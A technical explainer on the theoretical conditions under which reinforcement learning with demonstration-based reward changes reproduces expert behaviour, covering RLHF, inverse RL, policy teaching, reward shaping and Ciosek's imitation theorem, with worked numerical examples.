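# When reinforcement learning on a modified reward reproduces demonstrated behaviour: the theoretical guarantees

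## What it means for a trained policy to imitate demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training shifts it towards actions that bring more reward. Imitation learning instead starts from demonstrations, which are records of the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took in them. A developer can combine the two by turning demonstrations into reward, either by adding reward to the demonstrated actions or by fitting a reward function to them, and then training a system on the result. The trained system sometimes acts as the expert did, and mathematical results from several fields help identify when.

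*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates training data with a prompt in which a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstrated answer offers an apology, a reason and a new deadline, while the rejected answer tells the student to just say they were busy. Suppose a reward function gives the demonstrated answer 1 and the rejected answer 2, and a developer then adds 2 to the demonstrated answer, which now leads by 3 to 2. If these are the only possible answers and training finds the one with the highest reward, the model will always give the demonstrated answer. But the usual training for language models also penalises departures from the starting model, so the demonstrated answer may still appear less than half the time. And if the reward function gives 5 to a third answer that nobody demonstrated,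 maximising reward produces that one.

### States, actions and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a car on a road can either steer or drift. Steering keeps it on the road and earns a reward of 1. Drifting earns 0 and lands it in a ditch, where it stays and earns 0 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much.

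A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The expert policy π_E always steers, while a learner on the road steers with probability 0.9 and drifts otherwise. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. For the expert, V(road) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, Q(road, steer) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and Q(road, drift) = 0. For the learner, V(road) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × V(road)), so V(road) is about 4.74.

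The occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, uses the normalised form

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which makes it a probability distribution. The expert's occupancy sits entirely on steering. The learner's puts about 0.47 on steering, 0.05 on drifting and 0.47 on the ditch. The expected return is then the average reward under ρ_π divided by 1 − γ, here 0.474 / 0.1 = 4.74 as before. That formula is linear in the occupancy measure, and a good deal of imitation theory rests on it.

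### Text generation as a decision process

Language models fit this setting with little adjustment. *From r to Q* (2024) defines the state as all the tokens (words or pieces of words) so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as appending that token. In an example from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the model starts from "The color of the sky" and generates "is", then "blue". Each choice determines the next state with certainty, whereas a robot's designer seldom knows the transition rule so exactly.

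There is also a coarser description, in which the whole response is one action and the prompt is the state. This is a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points to its main attraction: with deterministic transitions there are no dynamics to explore. The price is sparse feedback, one reward for a whole response. Scoring responses as wholes also explains, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), why virtually all implementations set γ to 1. A smaller γ would favour shorter answers, as Sun and van der Schaar note. (At γ = 1 the factor 1 − γ vanishes, so for responses of limited length one counts visits per run instead.)

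Zeng and colleagues describe language environments as "tree shaped and deterministic". Each partial response has exactly one history, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Two policies with the same distribution over responses therefore have the same next-token probabilities at every partial response they can reach. For text, matching occupancy is equivalent to matching the distribution of responses.

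### RLHF, behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts x with expert responses y and train the model to maximise the average of log π(y|x).

Next, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model r to their choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person shown prompt x prefers response y to y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Under this model, a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit.

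In the last step, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy π_ref, typically the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Over all possible policies the optimum has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy gives the apology 20% and the brush-off 80%. With β = 1, the optimum before the developer's change gives the apology 8%. Afterwards it gives 40%, even though the apology now has the higher reward. Halving β lifts that to 65%.

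RLHF uses demonstrations only in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and gets its reward from comparisons. Its last step, reinforcement learning, does not train the model to reproduce the demonstrated answers, and Zeng and colleagues attribute the discovery of good responses beyond those in the SFT data partly to the reward model and reinforcement learning. RLHF as practised is therefore not an imitation method, although its last step becomes one if the reward comes from demonstrations.

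Behavioural cloning, the simplest imitation method, fits a policy to the demonstrated state-action pairs by maximum likelihood. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the same procedure applied to text. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, this amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the expert policy to the learned one, so it recovers the expert's policy on the demonstrated prompts if the model class contains that policy. Cloning needs neither a reward nor any interaction with an environment. However, the data constrain the policy only in states the expert visited, and a mistake can lead the learner into other states, where its errors compound.

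Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) analysed a version that seeks the reward under which the expert beats every other policy by the widest margin, with a bonus for entropy, the randomness of a policy's choices. (They write it with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) If the reward can be any function of state and action and the fit is not regularized, then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward reproduces the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is the clearest positive answer to the opening question, but it assumes that the learner knows the expert's true occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon note that the exact version is not useful in large environments when the sample is finite. Most state-action pairs never appear in the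 data, and a policy that matched the data exactly could never visit them.

### Four senses of recovering the demonstrations

"Recovering the demonstrations" can mean at least four things:

- **Same actions:** π(a|s) equals π_E(a|s) in every demonstrated state.
- **Same occupancy:** the two policies visit every state-action pair equally often.
- **Same returns:** the two policies earn the same expected return under every bounded reward.
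- **Same reward:** the learned reward equals the one the expert was maximising.

If the demonstrations cover every state the expert can reach and the match is exact, then matching actions, matching occupancy and matching returns are equivalent. Two policies that start from the same distribution and choose actions the same way in every state the expert visits will reach the same states equally often. Conversely, *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that policies with equal occupancy measures are the same in every visited state. Ho and Ermon quote a broader statement, that only one policy has a given occupancy measure. The narrower statement is safer, because the formula behind the broader one divides ρ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives zero over zero in an unvisited state. For example, the expert driver never enters the ditch, so a perfect match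 does not determine how the learner behaves there.

Partial coverage breaks the equivalence. A learner can copy every demonstrated stretch of road and still leave it at a bend the recordings missed.

Returns are linear in occupancy, so equal occupancies give equal returns for every reward. If the occupancies differ at some state-action pair, a reward of 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere gives different returns. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, gives an approximate version in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If the average reward per step differs by at most ε for every reward between 0 and 1, the distance is at most ε. If the distance is at most ε, the average rewards differ by at most 2ε. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because the largest gap occurs when the reward is 1 on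 the pairs the expert visits more often than the imitator and 0 elsewhere, and that gap equals the distance. For the two drivers, the largest gap and the distance are both about 0.53.

Approximate agreement on actions is a much weaker guarantee. On the road, the learner disagrees with the expert only 10% of the time, yet more than half of its occupancy has moved elsewhere. Bergerault and colleagues record two standard bounds on the loss in return, for rewards between −1 and 1. The bound based on cloning error gives 20 for this learner, which is uninformative because no two policies' returns can differ by more than 20. The bound based on occupancy error gives 10.5, and the loss reaches 10.5 when the reward is 1 for steering and −1 for everything else.

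Matching the expert's performance under the one reward of interest is a weaker requirement than matching its behaviour. If a question has two correct answers and the demonstrator always gives one of them, a model that always gives the other earns full reward without imitating the demonstrator. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) therefore makes reward the goal and treats cloning as only one way to earn it.

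Behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward, however much data there is. The soft-optimal policy is the unique policy that maximises reward plus an entropy or KL term. Kang restates a result that Magnac and Thesmar proved for economic choice models in 2002. For any bounded function Φ of the state, the soft-optimal policy stays the same if we add Φ(s) minus γ times the expected Φ of the next state to r(s, a), and two rewards share a soft-optimal policy only if they differ by a term of this kind. The change also preserves ordinary optimal policies, as the car example shows. If Φ is 5 on the road and 0 in the ditch, a step of steering now earns 1.5 and drifting into the ditch earns 5. But steering for ever returns 15 against 5 for drifting, the same lead of 10 as before.

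*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that, for a policy that gives every action some probability, any value function is consistent with exactly one reward, so many different rewards can explain the same policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a further ambiguity in the rewards of state-action pairs that the optimal policy never visits. Fixing the reward of one known action in each state removes the ambiguity in Kang's setting, but that reward can't be determined from demonstrations alone.

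Ambiguity in the reward matters less for imitation than it might seem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that it is harmless when all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome. But the added term depends on the transition rule, so a reward that reproduces the expert in one environment may fail to in another. Even the right reward guarantees the expert's behaviour only if the expert was optimal for it and the optimum is unique, and ordinary reward maximisation does not ensure uniqueness when actions tie.

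### What the guarantees depend on

Whether a trained policy imitates the demonstrations depends first on the size of the reward change. Adding 2 was enough to put the apology ahead, but adding 0.5 would not have been. Imitation also depends on coverage, because demonstrations provide little information about states and actions they do not contain.

Every MDP of the kind Ciosek studies has a deterministic optimal policy, so he concludes that a single run of ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward cannot in general reproduce an expert who randomises. With a KL penalty, by contrast, the optimal policy for any finite reward gives some probability to every response the reference policy could give, so it can approach a deterministic expert but not equal one.

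Most of the theorems also describe an exact optimum, which training a neural network is not guaranteed to find. Zeng and colleagues raise this problem for behavioural cloning, where they know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance. The reward also has to be accurate for answers that were not demonstrated, or the optimal policy will favour one whose reward is mistakenly high.

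The guarantees come from imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning, reward design and the theory of KL-regularised training. Each depends on its own subset of these requirements, and no single theorem covers RLHF as developers practise it.

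## How large a reward change makes demonstrated actions optimal

In the late-assignment example, any bonus above 1 puts the apology ahead of the brush-off, and adding a third answer with a reward of 5 raises the threshold to 4. For a single choice, the threshold is the gap between the demonstrated action's reward and that of the best alternative. In a sequence of choices, each action also affects which rewards are available later, so the threshold depends on gaps in action values.

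Suppose the developer knows the original reward and training finds an exact optimum, with no KL penalty. Suppose also that there are finitely many states and actions, that γ is below 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

### When a policy is optimal

A policy is optimal if no single deviation from it increases the expected return from any state. That is, Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every state and action, where Q and V are the policy's own values. Checking single deviations is enough because if none of them increases the return, no series of them does either.

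Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this test into a condition on the reward. They let the reward depend only on the state and write it as a vector R. The matrix P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those for an agent that takes action a everywhere. The policy's values satisfy V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the remaining step. Since R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, comparing actions means comparing the states they lead to, so the policy is optimal exactly when P_πV ≥ P_aV in every state. Substituting for V gives

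(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

For the car, let R be 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch. Under the expert policy, the road again has value 10 and the ditch 0, so the left-hand side for drifting is 10 on the road. It is 0 in the ditch, because the car's actions there make no difference. Steering is therefore optimal.

If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero for every policy and every action, and the condition holds. Every policy then earns a return of zero, so all of them are optimal, including the expert's. An optimiser given this reward may return the expert's policy or one that always drifts. Imitation is guaranteed only if, in every state that matters, every other action is worse than the expert's by a strictly positive margin.

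Work on policy teaching includes such a margin in the problem. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes a teacher who wants a student to form good study habits and can offer gold stars, but can't make the student's choices. The student maximises its own reward plus the stars. In *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the teacher has a particular target policy, and the right-hand side of the Ng-Russell condition is a small positive number ε instead of zero. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines a margin on whole policies. A policy is ε-robust optimal if its score, the return multiplied by 1 − γ, exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by at least ε.

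Rewards on states alone sometimes can't give the target policy any margin over the alternatives. Zhang and Parkes give an example with two states, in which the agent can stay or move to the other state and the target policy always stays. If one state has a higher reward, an agent in the other does better to move. If the rewards are equal, the agent is indifferent. Rewards on state-action pairs can make any deterministic policy strictly best by giving the same positive reward to every pair that matches the policy and zero to all others.

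### A bonus in every state

Suppose we add a constant bonus c to the original reward r for the expert's action in every state. Let V and Q be the expert's values under r, and V_c and Q_c its values under the modified reward.

The expert collects the bonus at every step, so

V_c(s) = V(s) + c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = V(s) + c/(1 − γ).

An agent that takes some other action a, and follows the expert from then on, misses only the first bonus:

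Q_c(s, a) = Q(s, a) + γc/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

V_c(s) − Q_c(s, a) = c − [Q(s, a) − V(s)].

The bracket is the one-step gain from deviating. If c exceeds its largest value over all states and all other actions, every deviation lowers the return and the expert policy is the unique optimum. If c equals that value, the expert policy is still optimal, but at least one deviation does equally well. If c is smaller, at least one deviation raises the return, so the expert policy isn't optimal.

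Suppose the car instead earns a reward of 12 once for drifting and nothing afterwards in the ditch. Steering for ever is still worth 10, so drifting is better by 2. With a bonus of 1 on steering and on sitting in the ditch (the only action there), steering is worth 10 + 10 = 20 and drifting 12 + 9 = 21, so drifting is still better. With a bonus of 3, steering is better, at 40 against 39. Most of the future bonuses cancel in the comparison because the car keeps collecting them in the ditch.

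If an optimiser may stop slightly short of the best policy, a positive margin is not enough to guarantee that it reproduces the expert's actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard identity that expresses the difference between two policies' scores as a sum over states. When a policy departs from the expert in one state, its loss in score is the margin there multiplied by the share of the policy's occupancy in that state. If the optimiser accepts any policy within ε of the best score, the margin in state s must therefore be at least ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is that share. With ε = 0.01, a state with a tenth of the occupancy needs a margin of 0.1 and one with a thousandth needs a margin of 10, so a bonus large enough for common states may be far too small for rare ones.

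### Demonstrations that cover only some states

Demonstrations rarely include every state. Let D be the set of states they include, and suppose that runs start in D and the expert's actions never lead out of it. The developer gives the bonus c only for the expert's actions in D.

Inside D the expert still collects c at every step, and its value is V(s) + c/(1 − γ) as before. The difference is in what can follow a deviation. The agent may now leave D for states where no demonstration constrains it, and there it can do whatever the original reward favours. Let Q*(s, a) be the original optimal action value, meaning the return from taking a and then acting as well as possible under r. After a deviation the agent can earn at most Q*(s, a) in original reward, and at most one bonus at each later step. Its total is at most

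Q*(s, a) + γc/(1 − γ).

Following the expert therefore yields a return at least c − [Q*(s, a) − V(s)] higher than taking action a in state s. If c exceeds the largest value of Q*(s, a) − V(s) over the states in D and the actions the expert doesn't take there, then every optimal policy takes the expert's action throughout D. Since the expert never leaves D, the trained agent doesn't either, so the actions it would take elsewhere don't matter.

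This condition is sufficient but often requires a larger bonus than necessary, since an agent may be unable to earn both the best original return and a full set of bonuses. A deviating agent can always earn Q*(s, a) without any bonuses, so the expert's action can't be optimal if c/(1 − γ) is less than Q*(s, a) − V(s). If the largest such gap, G, is positive, the true threshold lies between (1 − γ)G and G, and these bounds differ by a factor of ten when γ = 0.9.

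The car example shows both ends of the range. The gap is 2. When the demonstrations include the ditch, the bonus also applies there and the threshold is 2. When they leave the ditch out, a car that drifts loses all its future bonuses, so steering is better once 10 + 10c exceeds 12, which means c only has to exceed 0.2. In this example, wider coverage increases the bonus needed to make the demonstrated actions optimal.

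The argument fails if chance can carry the expert outside D. Suppose a driver at a junction takes a narrow bridge. Half the time the car reaches the main road, where the driver steers safely forever, and half the time it slides into a ditch that the recordings happen to miss. An undemonstrated side lane always reaches the main road. The bridge brings bonuses worth c + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10c = 5.5c, since the car collects nothing in the ditch. The lane earns no bonus at the junction but 0.9 × 10c = 9c afterwards. Each unit of bonus therefore raises the lane's value by 3.5 relative to the bridge's. If the bridge was originally worth 7 more than the lane, any bonus above 2 makes the lane optimal, and increasing the bonus further widens the gap.

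As c grows, the original reward matters less, and the agent comes to maximise the discounted number of steps that earn a bonus. An expert who never leaves D achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). If the expert can fall out of D, it may fall short of this maximum, in which case increasing c doesn't help. Including the ditch in the demonstrations and giving the bonus there would restore the guarantee.

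Runs that end cause a similar failure, because the derivation assumes that the expert collects the bonus for ever. Suppose an expert walks from square A to square B and then to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. This route is optimal without any bonus. With a bonus of 0.3 on each of the expert's two moves and γ = 0.9, it is worth 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.27 = 1.47. An agent that moves back and forth between A and B for ever collects 0.3 on every second step, for a total of 0.3/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so it does better than the expert. If the developer continues the 0.3 bonus at every step after the goal, the expert's route is worth 3.9 and is again the better of the two.

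### The least costly change

A constant bonus is easy to analyse but is rarely the smallest change that works. Policy teaching treats the size of the change as an optimisation problem, because incentives are limited. When the agent's reward is known, Zhang and Parkes use a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, to minimise the discounted incentives the agent will collect while following a chosen policy. The solution must satisfy the Ng-Russell condition with margin ε, and the incentives can't be negative or exceed a budget in total.

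Banihashem and colleagues also allow the designer to lower rewards. They measure cost by the L2 distance between the old and new rewards, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Where actions don't affect later states, they give the exact solution. A contextual bandit, such as a collection of separate prompts each answered once, fits this description. Each state then becomes a problem of its own. Let r(d) be the original reward of the demonstrated action d, and m = ε/μ(s) the required margin. The solution sets a ceiling x, lowers every other action above x to x, leaves the actions below it alone, and places the demonstrated action at x + m. The ceiling solves

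Σ [r(a) − x]⁺ = x + m − r(d),

where the sum runs over the other actions and [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The left side is the total amount by which other actions fall and the right side is the amount by which the demonstrated action rises. They are equal at the optimum because, with squared costs, a slightly higher ceiling would then cost as much in extra rise as it saved in smaller falls.

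As an example, suppose a state has three actions with rewards 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the expert demonstrated the second, and the margin is 0.1. Only the first action's reward is above the ceiling x, so the decrease in its reward must equal the increase in the demonstrated action's reward: 1.0 − x = x + 0.1 − 0.8, which gives x = 0.85.

| Action | Original reward | Cheapest change | Raising only the demonstrated action |
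|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Second (demonstrated) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L2 cost | | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Both methods change rewards by 0.30 in total, but splitting the change gives a smaller L2 distance because two changes of 0.15 have a smaller sum of squares than one of 0.30. This difference shrinks as more undemonstrated actions have high rewards. With n undemonstrated actions at 1.0 instead of one, the smallest sufficient change has an L2 distance of 0.30 × √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.245 for two such actions and 0.299 for a hundred. A language model can give a vast number of answers to a prompt. If many of them have higher rewards than the demonstrated answer, raising only the demonstrated answer's reward is close to the smallest sufficient change.

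When actions affect later states, the smallest sufficient change can alter rewards in states the expert never visits. For the car that earns 12 by drifting, raising the reward for steering by 0.2 makes the two options equally good. So does raising it by 0.11 while lowering the reward for the ditch by 0.10 per step and for the drift itself by 0.01, which has an L2 size of about 0.15 instead of 0.2. A strict margin requires a slightly larger change in both cases. Banihashem and colleagues bound the size of the smallest change in such problems using gaps in the original optimal action values, but the bounds are loose. In this example they are 0.01 and 0.28, before adding a term for the margin.

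The problem becomes much harder when the designer will accept any policy from a set, such as all policies that avoid certain actions in certain states. The set can contain exponentially many policies, and the designer wants the one that requires the smallest reward change. Banihashem and colleagues prove that even approximating this smallest change is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor only slightly smaller than the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For a single fixed policy, they give an efficient approximate method. The problem is also easy when actions don't affect later states, as with separate prompts that each have several acceptable answers, because the designer can choose the acceptable action with the highest original reward in each state.

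Zhang and Parkes found a similar divide. If the teacher wants the most valuable policy that a limited budget of incentives can induce, rather than one chosen in advance, the problem is NP-hard. Their proof shows that the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a limited carrying capacity, can be written as a case of the teacher's problem. Each item is a burden to the agent but valuable to the teacher, and the incentives needed to get the agent to carry it use up part of the budget.

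Even the smallest reward change that makes a chosen policy optimal can be a worse solution than inducing a different policy. In one of Banihashem and colleagues' simulations, an agent prefers to walk on grass that the designer wants to protect. The researchers scored each solution by the size of the reward change minus the agent's performance, with lower scores better. Inducing the best-performing route that avoided the grass scored 9.46. Their local search, which tries other acceptable policies one state at a time, scored 7.92 by sending the agent to a different goal, where its performance was lower but which required a smaller reward change.

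All these calculations require the size of the original reward as well as its optimal policy. Multiplying every reward in a problem by a thousand leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the required bonus a thousand times larger. Zhang and Parkes point out that a five-dollar discount won't sway someone buying a car. In their method, a teacher who doesn't know the agent's reward guesses one, offers the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and watches what the agent does. If the agent doesn't respond as intended, the teacher can rule out the guess and add further constraints on the true reward. The process ends after finitely many rounds, either with incentives that work or with proof that none exist within the limits. *Policy Teaching through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

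### Potential-based shaping leaves the optimum alone

Developers often add rewards near demonstrations for a different purpose, to help an agent learn a task faster. A badly designed extra reward can change the task. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, recall an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal but instead rode in a loop, repeatedly collecting the extra reward.

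Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of addition that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run the additions telescope:

Σ_t γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = −Φ(s_0).

Every later potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so these terms cancel. Only the starting potential remains, which is the same for every policy. The change to the car's rewards that left steering's lead at 10 was of this kind, with the sign of Φ reversed.

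In terms of the earlier derivation, shaping lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the gain from deviating stays the same however large the potential is, whereas a constant bonus reduces that gain by c. Shaping therefore can't make an agent imitate an expert who was suboptimal under the original reward.

When runs end, the potential must be zero in the final states, as it is in Skalse and colleagues' definition, because otherwise the total reward includes an extra term that depends on where the run finished. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the decision process, only additions of this form are certain to preserve optimal policies. In a particular environment, other changes also preserve optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all the changes that do. One example is a bonus for taking the actions of an expert who is already optimal, collected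 at every step for ever.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) built a potential from demonstrations that depends on both state and action. It is 1 for a demonstrated state-action pair, falls off along a bell curve for the same action in less similar states, and is close to 0 where no similar state has a demonstration of that action. In Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole, they used a 128-step demonstration from a near-optimal agent that made 5% of its moves at random. The shaped learner improved much faster than one without demonstrations. It also reached near-optimal play with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than those a decision tree needed to copy the demonstrator directly. With the longest demonstrations, the decision tree did better, which Brys and colleagues attribute to its smoothing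 out the random moves.

They also tested a poor demonstrator in a version of Super Mario, using a single run by an agent that averaged under 1,000 points. Here they used the potential to set the learner's initial action values instead of adding it to the reward. Learning was again faster than without demonstrations. Brys and colleagues argue that flaws in the demonstrations don't compromise the eventual optimum, because the demonstrations influence exploration and not the final goal.

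When the potential depends on the action, the telescoping sum leaves −Φ(s_0, a_0), which varies with the first action. Behboudian and colleagues note that the agent must therefore add the potential back to its learned values when it chooses an action. Suppose the demonstrated action has a value of 10 and a potential of 1, while another action has a value of 9.5 and a potential of 0. After shaping, the learned values are 9 and 9.5, so an agent that picks the larger one rejects the demonstrated action. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 10 and 9.5.

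Behboudian and colleagues found a related error in a later method that learns a changing potential from arbitrary advice. Its proponents had claimed that starting the potential at zero made the correction unnecessary, but the agent could still settle on a suboptimal policy. The proposed replacement biases the agent's choices towards the advice early in training instead of changing the reward. It gradually reduces that bias to zero, so bad advice has no lasting effect. A developer who wants the demonstrated behaviour even where the original reward favours something else needs a reward change that stays in place and is large enough to cancel the gain from deviating.

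## Rewarding only demonstrated actions

As the bonus on demonstrated actions grows, the original reward matters less. The developer can also drop the original reward, give 1 to every demonstrated state-action pair and 0 to everything else, and train on that. The developer then doesn't need to know how strongly the original reward favoured other actions.

Researchers used this reward before anyone had proved that it works. In *Random Expert Distillation*, Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019) first imagined a setting with finitely many actions, in which the expert always takes the same action in a given state. They argued that if the expert's action in each state earns 1 and all others earn 0, a learner that explores at random will discover the rewarded actions and so imitate the expert exactly.

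The argument works only if runs never end, as the paper assumes. If reaching the goal ends the run, the agent that moves back and forth between squares A and B again earns more reward than the expert.

Rewarding only demonstrated actions is difficult when actions are continuous. A robot's motor command can take any value in a range, so random exploration will almost never hit the demonstrated value, and all other values earn 0, however close they are. Wang and colleagues therefore reward closeness to the demonstrations. They give one neural network fixed random weights and train a second to predict its output on the demonstrated state-action pairs. The prediction error is small near the demonstrations and larger elsewhere, and the reward is exp(−σ × error), with σ chosen so that demonstrated pairs earn close to 1.

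They tested the method on simulated robots, with four demonstrated runs per task. It matched or beat two rival imitation methods on most tasks but trailed both on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, it also needed a starting policy from behavioural cloning. In a driving game with one human demonstration, it covered an average distance of 4,825 without a collision, compared with 1,033 for cloning and 7,485 for the human. For that game, they added a penalty for ending a run far from anything the human had done.

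Later work found limits to the method. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) reports that it performs worse when demonstrations are sparse, and *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that it can perform poorly when the starting policy is far from the expert's.

### Ciosek's theorem

In a 2022 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ciosek pointed out that nobody had proved a guarantee for the 0/1 reward, even with unlimited demonstrations. He proved one for problems with finitely many states and actions. He judges a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run instead of by a discounted sum, so the occupancies ρ_E and ρ_I are the long-run shares of steps that the expert and the imitator spend on each state-action pair.

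The theorem has three assumptions:

- The expert is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in the same state.
- The expert's movement between states is irreducible, meaning that it eventually gets from any state to any other, and aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state don't follow a fixed rhythm such as every second step.
- The trained learner's movement is also irreducible and aperiodic.

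The example of the car and the ditch violates the second assumption, because a car that always steers never visits the ditch and a car in the ditch never leaves it. A delivery robot that keeps circling the same streets, with random delays, would satisfy the assumption.

The guarantee also depends on the mixing time τ, which measures how quickly the expert's starting point stops mattering. It is the smallest number of steps after which, from any start, the distribution of the expert's state is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of its long-run distribution. Let |S| be the number of states and N the number of demonstrated steps, and choose an error η and a failure probability δ. If

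N ≥ max{800|S|, 450 log(2/δ)} · τ³/η²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner that maximises the 0/1 reward has an occupancy within η of the expert's in total variation. For every reward between 0 and 1, its average per step is also at most η below the expert's. The developer doesn't need to know which reward the expert was pursuing.

### Why high reward forces agreement

The first half of Ciosek's proof works out what the expert itself would earn from the 0/1 reward. The expert loses reward only in states that the recording missed. Those states have a share of zero in the recording, so their true share can't exceed the total variation distance between the recorded frequencies and the expert's long-run occupancy. Standard results on Markov chains bound that distance by

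κ = ε + √(8|S|τ/N),

with a failure probability of at most 2 exp(−ε²N/(4.5τ)), where the proof is free to choose ε. The expert therefore earns at least 1 − κ per step. An optimal learner earns at least as much as the expert does.

The second half shows that a learner with such a high reward must behave like the expert. The learner takes a demonstrated action on all but a fraction κ of its steps. Because the expert is deterministic, the demonstrated action in a state is always the expert's action there. The learner's run therefore consists of stretches in which it matches the expert, separated by occasional departures.

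A departure may leave the learner in an unusual state, but it then follows the expert again, and its distribution over states moves back towards the expert's. The bound on the remaining distance halves every τ steps, so the distances over all later steps sum to at most τ(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2τ. Ciosek bounds the lost reward by twice this sum, or 4τ. Each departure therefore reduces the total reward by at most 1 for the step itself and 4τ during the recovery, so the average loss per step is at most κ(1 + 4τ). Requiring this to be at most η, solving for N and rounding up gives the theorem.

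The written proof has a gap here. It treats streaks of a given length as ordinary samples of the expert's behaviour, but how long a streak lasts can depend on the states it passes through. If the learner errs in only one state, for example, the long streaks are the ones that avoided it.

A different argument closes the gap. Applying one step of the expert's policy to the learner's long-run distribution over states changes that distribution by at most κ, because the two policies disagree on only that share of steps. Applying the expert's policy repeatedly brings the distribution to the expert's own, and the effect of the initial difference fades at the rate just described, so the total change is at most 2τκ. Counting the disagreements over actions adds κ. The distance between the occupancies is therefore at most κ(1 + 2τ), which is smaller than Ciosek's bound, so his theorem still holds.

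The second half doesn't require an optimal learner. A developer who measures an average 0/1 reward of 0.99 knows that κ is 0.01. If τ is 2, the learner is within 0.05 of the expert. If τ is 100, the bound is 2.01, which is uninformative because the distance can't exceed 1.

### The bound in numbers, and the experiments

For 10 states, τ = 2, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the larger term in the maximum is 800 × 10 = 8,000, since 450 log(40) is about 1,660. The theorem then requires 8,000 × 8/0.01 = 6.4 million demonstrated steps. With the tighter factor 1 + 2τ and no rounding, the same argument requires 1.6 million.

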